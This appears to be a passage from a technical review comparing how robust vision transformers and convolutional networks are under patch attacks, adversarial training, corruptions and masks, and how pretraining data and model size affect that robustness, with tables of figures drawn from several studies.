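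Croce and Hein's patch attack was unusually thorough, trying all 196 positions on the ViT's grid and 169 positions centred on the corners where four input patches meet. After 20 steps at each position, it continued with the most promising fifth for another 480 steps. Against models without adversarial training, it reduced accuracy to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50, whereas Fu and colleagues had measured 6.25% and 24.00% on different images. ResNet-50's large lead in the earlier test may therefore be largely due to a limited search for the best position. Croce and Hein also reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% with a patch fixed in the corner, compared with the 13.1% that Lovisotto and colleagues had reported.

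L∞ training raised accuracy under the thorough attack to 21.4% for DeiT-S and to 14.5% for Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50. Some of that difference could come from DeiT-S's stronger augmentation, which included CutMix.

The order was the opposite for the smaller DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 that Fu and colleagues trained against the same L∞ limit. ResNet-18's lead with two patches, mentioned earlier, continued with three and four:

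| Test | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 66.35% | 60.13% |
| L∞ attack, 2 grey levels | 41.83% | 37.18% |
| 1 patch | 22.48% | 23.48% |
| 2 patches | 6.25% | 11.58% |
| 3 patches | 2.64% | 6.09% |
| 4 patches | 0.72% | 2.69% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against a single patch by 18.5 points for DeiT-Ti and 10.8 for ResNet-18. DeiT-Ti was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images and under L∞ attacks, but not under patch attacks. The two studies differ in model size, training and attack, so they don't directly contradict each other. Patch position may be especially important. Croce and Hein found that patches covering distinctive parts of the object did the most damage to adversarially trained models, whereas Fu and colleagues chose positions by attention or gradient instead of trying them all.

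Adversarial training may also make it harder for an attack to concentrate attention on one token. In Croce and Hein's examples, the last-layer heads of an ordinary DeiT-S produced sparse and similar attention maps, while those of the L∞-trained model focused on different parts of the object. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that training a simplified ViT against moderately large perturbations can leave its attention weights almost uniform. Uniform weights would stop one token from dominating, but the attention maps of the L∞-trained DeiT-S are clearly not uniform.

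Under optimised non-Lp distortions of the whole image, the L∞-trained ViT-B/16 had a small lead over ConvNeXt-B, 3.5 points on ImageNet-UA. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for common corruptions on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained ResNet was 79.2% accurate, the ViT 71.9% and PVTv2 69.1%. The ResNet led because of its higher clean accuracy, since corruption lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points and each transformer's by 6.9. On ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, the hybrids CoAtNet and ViTAE did better than the CNNs on both clean and corrupted images.

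## How much of the difference is pretraining data and model size?

Pretraining data can decide whether a ViT or a ResNet is more robust. A large ViT trained only on ImageNet does worse on corrupted images than a ResNet of similar size, but it does better when pretrained on ten times as many images. Data and size still leave much unexplained, because two ViTs with the same amount of data and the same number of parameters can differ by more than ten points. Nearly all the evidence comes from distortions that were not optimised against a particular model, so it may not apply to patches or warps that are.

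### ViTs overtake ResNets as the dataset grows

The three versions of each ViT and ResNet that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested, pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, all had a final round of training on ImageNet. ViT-L/16, with 307 million parameters, is close in size to ResNet-101x3, a ResNet-101 with three times the usual number of channels and 401 million parameters. These are their accuracies:

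| Pretraining data | Model | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3% | 53.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L/16 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5% | 63.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 76.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3% | 69.2% | 62.6% | 40.2% |

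Pretraining on ImageNet-21k took the ViT from 4 points behind on ImageNet-C to 7 points ahead. Clean accuracy doesn't explain this lead, because the two models' clean accuracies differed by only 0.6 points. Pretraining on JFT-300M, which has over 20 times as many images, added about 6 more points to both models and left the gap unchanged. The largest ViT's lead over the largest ResNet shrank slightly with JFT-300M, from 5.8 to 5.3 points, although Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe the ViTs' advantage as more pronounced with that dataset.

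They also conclude that ViTs trained only on ImageNet are less robust than comparable ResNets. The smaller ViT-B/16 is an exception. Trained only on ImageNet, it scored 52.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with 50.2% for a ResNet-101 with half as many parameters and 51.1% for a ResNet-50x3 with more than twice as many.

An optimised attack produced the opposite trend. These are the accuracies of four pairs under PGD with an L∞ limit of one grey level, with the ViT's figure first:

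| Pair | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 | 14.3%, 2.0% | 10.3%, 10.5% | 5.4%, 8.1% |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 17.2%, 4.8% | 15.9%, 13.0% | 9.5%, 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 13.0%, 7.3% | 16.2%, 14.4% | 19.7%, 19.5% |
| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 16.0%, 10.5% | 24.7%, 13.9% | 17.6%, 17.9% |

The lead mentioned earlier, which ViTs had when trained on ImageNet alone, disappeared with JFT-300M pretraining. They then matched the CNNs in two pairs and trailed in the other two. The test used 1,000 images and an Lp attack, so it can't establish how pretraining data affects robustness to patches or rotations. But it is a reason not to assume that a lead on corrupted images gained through extra data will hold against gradient-based attacks.

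### The same reversal in a more controlled test

Those ViTs and ResNets came from separate projects with different training methods. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs on ImageNet with the same light augmentation. It still used different optimisers, SGD for the CNNs and AdamW for the transformers and MLP-Mixers. With this training, the five best models on ImageNet-C were all CNNs.

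Tang and colleagues then varied the training of a few models. Their ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the mCE, so higher is better:

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, shared recipe | 41.4 | 30.0 |
| Shared recipe with dropout | n/a | 40.5 |
| ImageNet, DeiT's recipe | n/a | 41.5 |
| Shared recipe with ImageNet-21k pretraining | 42.7 | 50.2 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k moved ViT-B/16 from 11.4 points behind ResNet-50 to 7.5 points ahead, while ResNet-50 gained only 1.3 points. However, the shared training recipe suited the ViT badly, giving it 66.7% clean accuracy compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Dropout alone removed most of the ViT's deficit on ImageNet-C, and DeiT's recipe removed all of it without extra images. Stronger regularisation can therefore replace some of the extra data a ViT needs. The ViT's larger size may also contribute to its lead after pretraining.

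Tang and colleagues found that ImageNet-21k pretraining made both vision transformers and convolutional networks less robust to the worst of several Lp attacks, so extra data again did not help against optimised attacks. They did not test patch or spatial attacks.

Size and data don't determine robustness within a family either. Two of the CNNs, a Wide ResNet and a RepVGG, had almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, but the Wide ResNet scored 9.6% under the worst Lp attack and the RepVGG 4.1%.

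### Do ViTs gain more from size?

Transformers seem to gain more robustness from added size than convolutional networks do, but only with enough data. Among Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models pretrained on JFT-300M, ViT-H/14 has seven times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 and a third less error on ImageNet-C (21.3% versus 32.3%). ResNet-101x3 has nine times as many parameters as ResNet-101 and a quarter less error (30.9% versus 41.0%). ViT-H/14 also uses slightly smaller input patches than ViT-B/16, which may account for part of its gain.

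When the models were pretrained on ImageNet alone, the error rose from 47.8% for ViT-B/16 to 50.7% for the larger ViT-L/16, while ResNets kept improving with size. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViTs gained no more from size than ResNets did on most tests, although ImageNet-C was an exception.

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) also concludes that ViTs benefit more from scale than CNNs. It compares public pretrained models on classification, object detection, segmentation and image retrieval, using more than 1,500 training runs. Across all tasks, the rank correlation between a model's performance and the size of its pretraining dataset was 0.72 for ViTs and 0.33 for CNNs. The correlation between performance and number of parameters was 0.58 for ViTs and 0.35 for CNNs.

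A rank correlation measures how consistently performance rises with scale, not how much it rises, and the plain ViTs came in only two sizes. The clean accuracies are more direct evidence. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of training on ImageNet alone raised ViT-B's accuracy from 79.2% to 84.5% and ConvNeXt-B's from 83.9% to 85.9%. The extra data shrank ConvNeXt-B's lead from 4.7 points to 1.3 but didn't reverse it.

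ConvNeXt-B also came first on unfamiliar images, including sketches, renditions and difficult photographs. SwinV2-B, an updated Swin, was second and CLIP's ViT-B third. The first two were pretrained on about 14 million images and CLIP's ViT-B on more than two billion captioned images, so a better design or better labels can make up for having much less data. Goldblum and colleagues tested almost nothing larger than ConvNeXt-B and warn that transformers might outperform CNNs at larger sizes. Their only adversarial test used PGD with an L∞ limit, under which ViTs were more vulnerable than CNNs.

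### Thirty-six models under masks and other distortions

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate data from size across 36 public models. The models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests fall into six categories:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
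- a semi-transparent pattern of circles laid over the image, at four strengths
- a semi-transparent grid of polygons, in seven versions
- the object cut out and placed on a black or randomly textured background
- ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-R

None of these tests uses gradients or searches for a worst case, so they are closer to common corruptions, although Zimmerli and colleagues call them all black-box attacks.

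One of the hardest geometric masks is a seven-by-seven grid of hexagons, each containing a second hexagon, at half opacity. Six people viewed images from ten easy classes through this mask and labelled 93.3% of them correctly. ViT-B/16 scored 59.5% and ResNet-50 scored 26.2%.

Three epochs of fine-tuning were enough to overturn the ViT's apparently large advantage. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with a fainter mask, made of triangles, on half of the training images. Its accuracy under the hexagon mask rose to 87.2%, with no change in architecture or size, though it did worse on masks in colours it hadn't trained on. ViT-B/16 had no such training, so the experiment doesn't show which family would gain more from it.

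### Why the effect of data shrinks

For each model, Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the fooling rates within each category and then across the six. Let F be this overall fooling rate in per cent, D the number of training images and P the number of parameters. Fitting data and size separately gave

$$F=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D$$

$$F=141.18-13.39\log_{10}P$$

A tenfold increase in data therefore goes with a fooling rate about 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with one about 13.4 points lower. Fitting both together gave

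$$F=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}P$$

The figure for data falls from 3.16 to 0.46 because larger datasets usually go with larger models. The correlation between dataset size and model size is 0.59, or about 0.65 between their logarithms, which are what the formulas use. Among these 36 models, ten times as much data goes with about 1.6 times as many parameters, an increase of 0.216 in log₁₀P. The first formula credits the data with the benefit of those extra parameters:

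$$0.46+12.53\times0.216\approx3.2$$

The joint figure is still a poor estimate of what more data would do for a given model. Two comparisons within the same results keep the size and most of the architecture fixed. CLIP's ViT-L/14 had an overall fooling rate of 27.1% after training on 400 million images from the MetaCLIP collection, and 24.3% after training on 2.5 billion. The rate therefore fell by 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, although the two versions also used different activation functions. The fooling rate of BEiTv2-B, a successor to BEiT, fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when its fine-tuning included ImageNet-21k, or about 5 points per tenfold increase.

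Differences in training and testing can hide such gains. The CLIP models trained on up to five billion images, but they were tested by matching photographs to written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. Most models with smaller datasets did train on those labels. The quality of the data matters too. DINOv2's largest model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest fooling rate of all, 10.3%.

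A single figure for the effect of data also averages over very different tests. On ImageNet-R, the fooling rate was 42.6% for ViT-L/16, trained on 14 million images, and 8.3% for CLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on 2.5 billion. Under the circle masks, the rates were much closer, at 54.0% and 46.7%. A large collection of web images probably includes many paintings and drawings like those in ImageNet-R, but few photographs overlaid with translucent circles.

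The effect of size varies as well. Among the DINOv2 models, which were all trained on the same images, a 50-fold increase in parameters lowered the fooling rate from 32.6% to 10.3%, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/32, with the same data and image resolution, lowered it by only about 1 point, or 2 points per tenfold increase. The joint formula gives every model the same benefit from size, so it can't represent these differences or Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding that a ViT benefits from size only if it is trained on enough data.

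### Why the fit can't measure architecture

The joint formula has no term for architecture, so it predicts the same fooling rate for a ViT and a CNN with equal data and size. Adding such a term would not help much with these models, because only three of the 36 consist mainly of convolutions. Two of those three, ResNet-50 and the image classifier YOLO11m, are also among the three smallest models and were trained only on ImageNet.

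These two models had high overall fooling rates, at 47.5% and 52.3%, but a regression can't separate the effects of convolution, small size and limited data. They may also account for some of the apparent effect of size. Any estimate for larger CNNs would depend on ConvNeXt-L alone.

### Four large models with the same data

A direct comparison is more informative. ConvNeXt-L, SwinV2-L, ViT-L/16 and BEiT-L/16 all trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. ConvNeXt-L and SwinV2-L each have 198 million parameters, and the other two have 307 million. These fooling rates come from Zimmerli and colleagues' separate results for each category:

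| Test | ConvNeXt-L | SwinV2-L | ViT-L/16 | BEiT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 4.6% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Circle masks, average | 31.8% | 9.5% | 54.0% | 35.5% |
| Circle mask, strongest | 49.6% | 12.2% | 91.1% | 71.0% |
| Polygon masks, average | 21.2% | 17.0% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| Hexagon mask, half opacity | 43.2% | 47.2% | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| New backgrounds, average | 13.9% | 24.9% | 20.6% | 15.3% |
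| ImageNet-R | 32.6% | 29.7% | 42.6% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 19.9% | 16.4% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Average of the six categories | 20.7% | 16.8% | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Prediction from data and size | 30.4% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

The paper's own summary table gives lower overall averages because it leaves out ImageNet-R.

ViT-L/16 did worse than ConvNeXt-L in all six categories, although it has 55% more parameters and the formula predicts it should do slightly better. Two-thirds of the gap comes from the circle and polygon masks. On common corruptions, the two models were only 1.4 points apart.

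Attention doesn't explain the ViT's poor result, since SwinV2-L also uses attention and had the lowest average. SwinV2-L and ConvNeXt-L match in data and size, and which one does better depends on the test. SwinV2-L was ahead in five categories, with its largest lead under circle masks. It was 11 points behind when the object appeared on a new background, mainly because of textured backgrounds.

BEiT-L/16 differs from ViT-L/16 mainly in its pretraining task, which is predicting hidden parts of images. Its average fooling rate was 10.8 points lower than ViT-L/16's and almost equal to ConvNeXt-L's, so training alone could account for the whole gap between ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-L. BEiT-L/16 beat ViT-L/16 in all five categories, not only on masks, for which predicting hidden parts might be especially good preparation.

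Image resolution is another possible cause. SwinV2-L and ViT-L/16 took 384-pixel images and BEiT-L/16 took 224-pixel ones, while Zimmerli and colleagues don't give ConvNeXt-L's resolution. The direction of any effect is hard to predict, because the smaller ViT-B/16, with 224-pixel images, did better than ViT-L/16 under circle masks (45.7% versus 54.0%) but much worse under polygon masks (61.9% versus 44.1%). The paper also doesn't describe the four training recipes, so even the close match between ConvNeXt-L and SwinV2-L doesn't separate the effects of convolution and attention from those of training.

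Even with the same data and model size, small design choices can matter as much as the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that differ only in their activation function. On corrupted medical images, changing the activation lowered the relative mean corruption error (mCE) from 1.00 to 0.70, slightly more than the gap between CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on the same images. On faces, the same change raised the relative mCE from 1.00 to 1.20.
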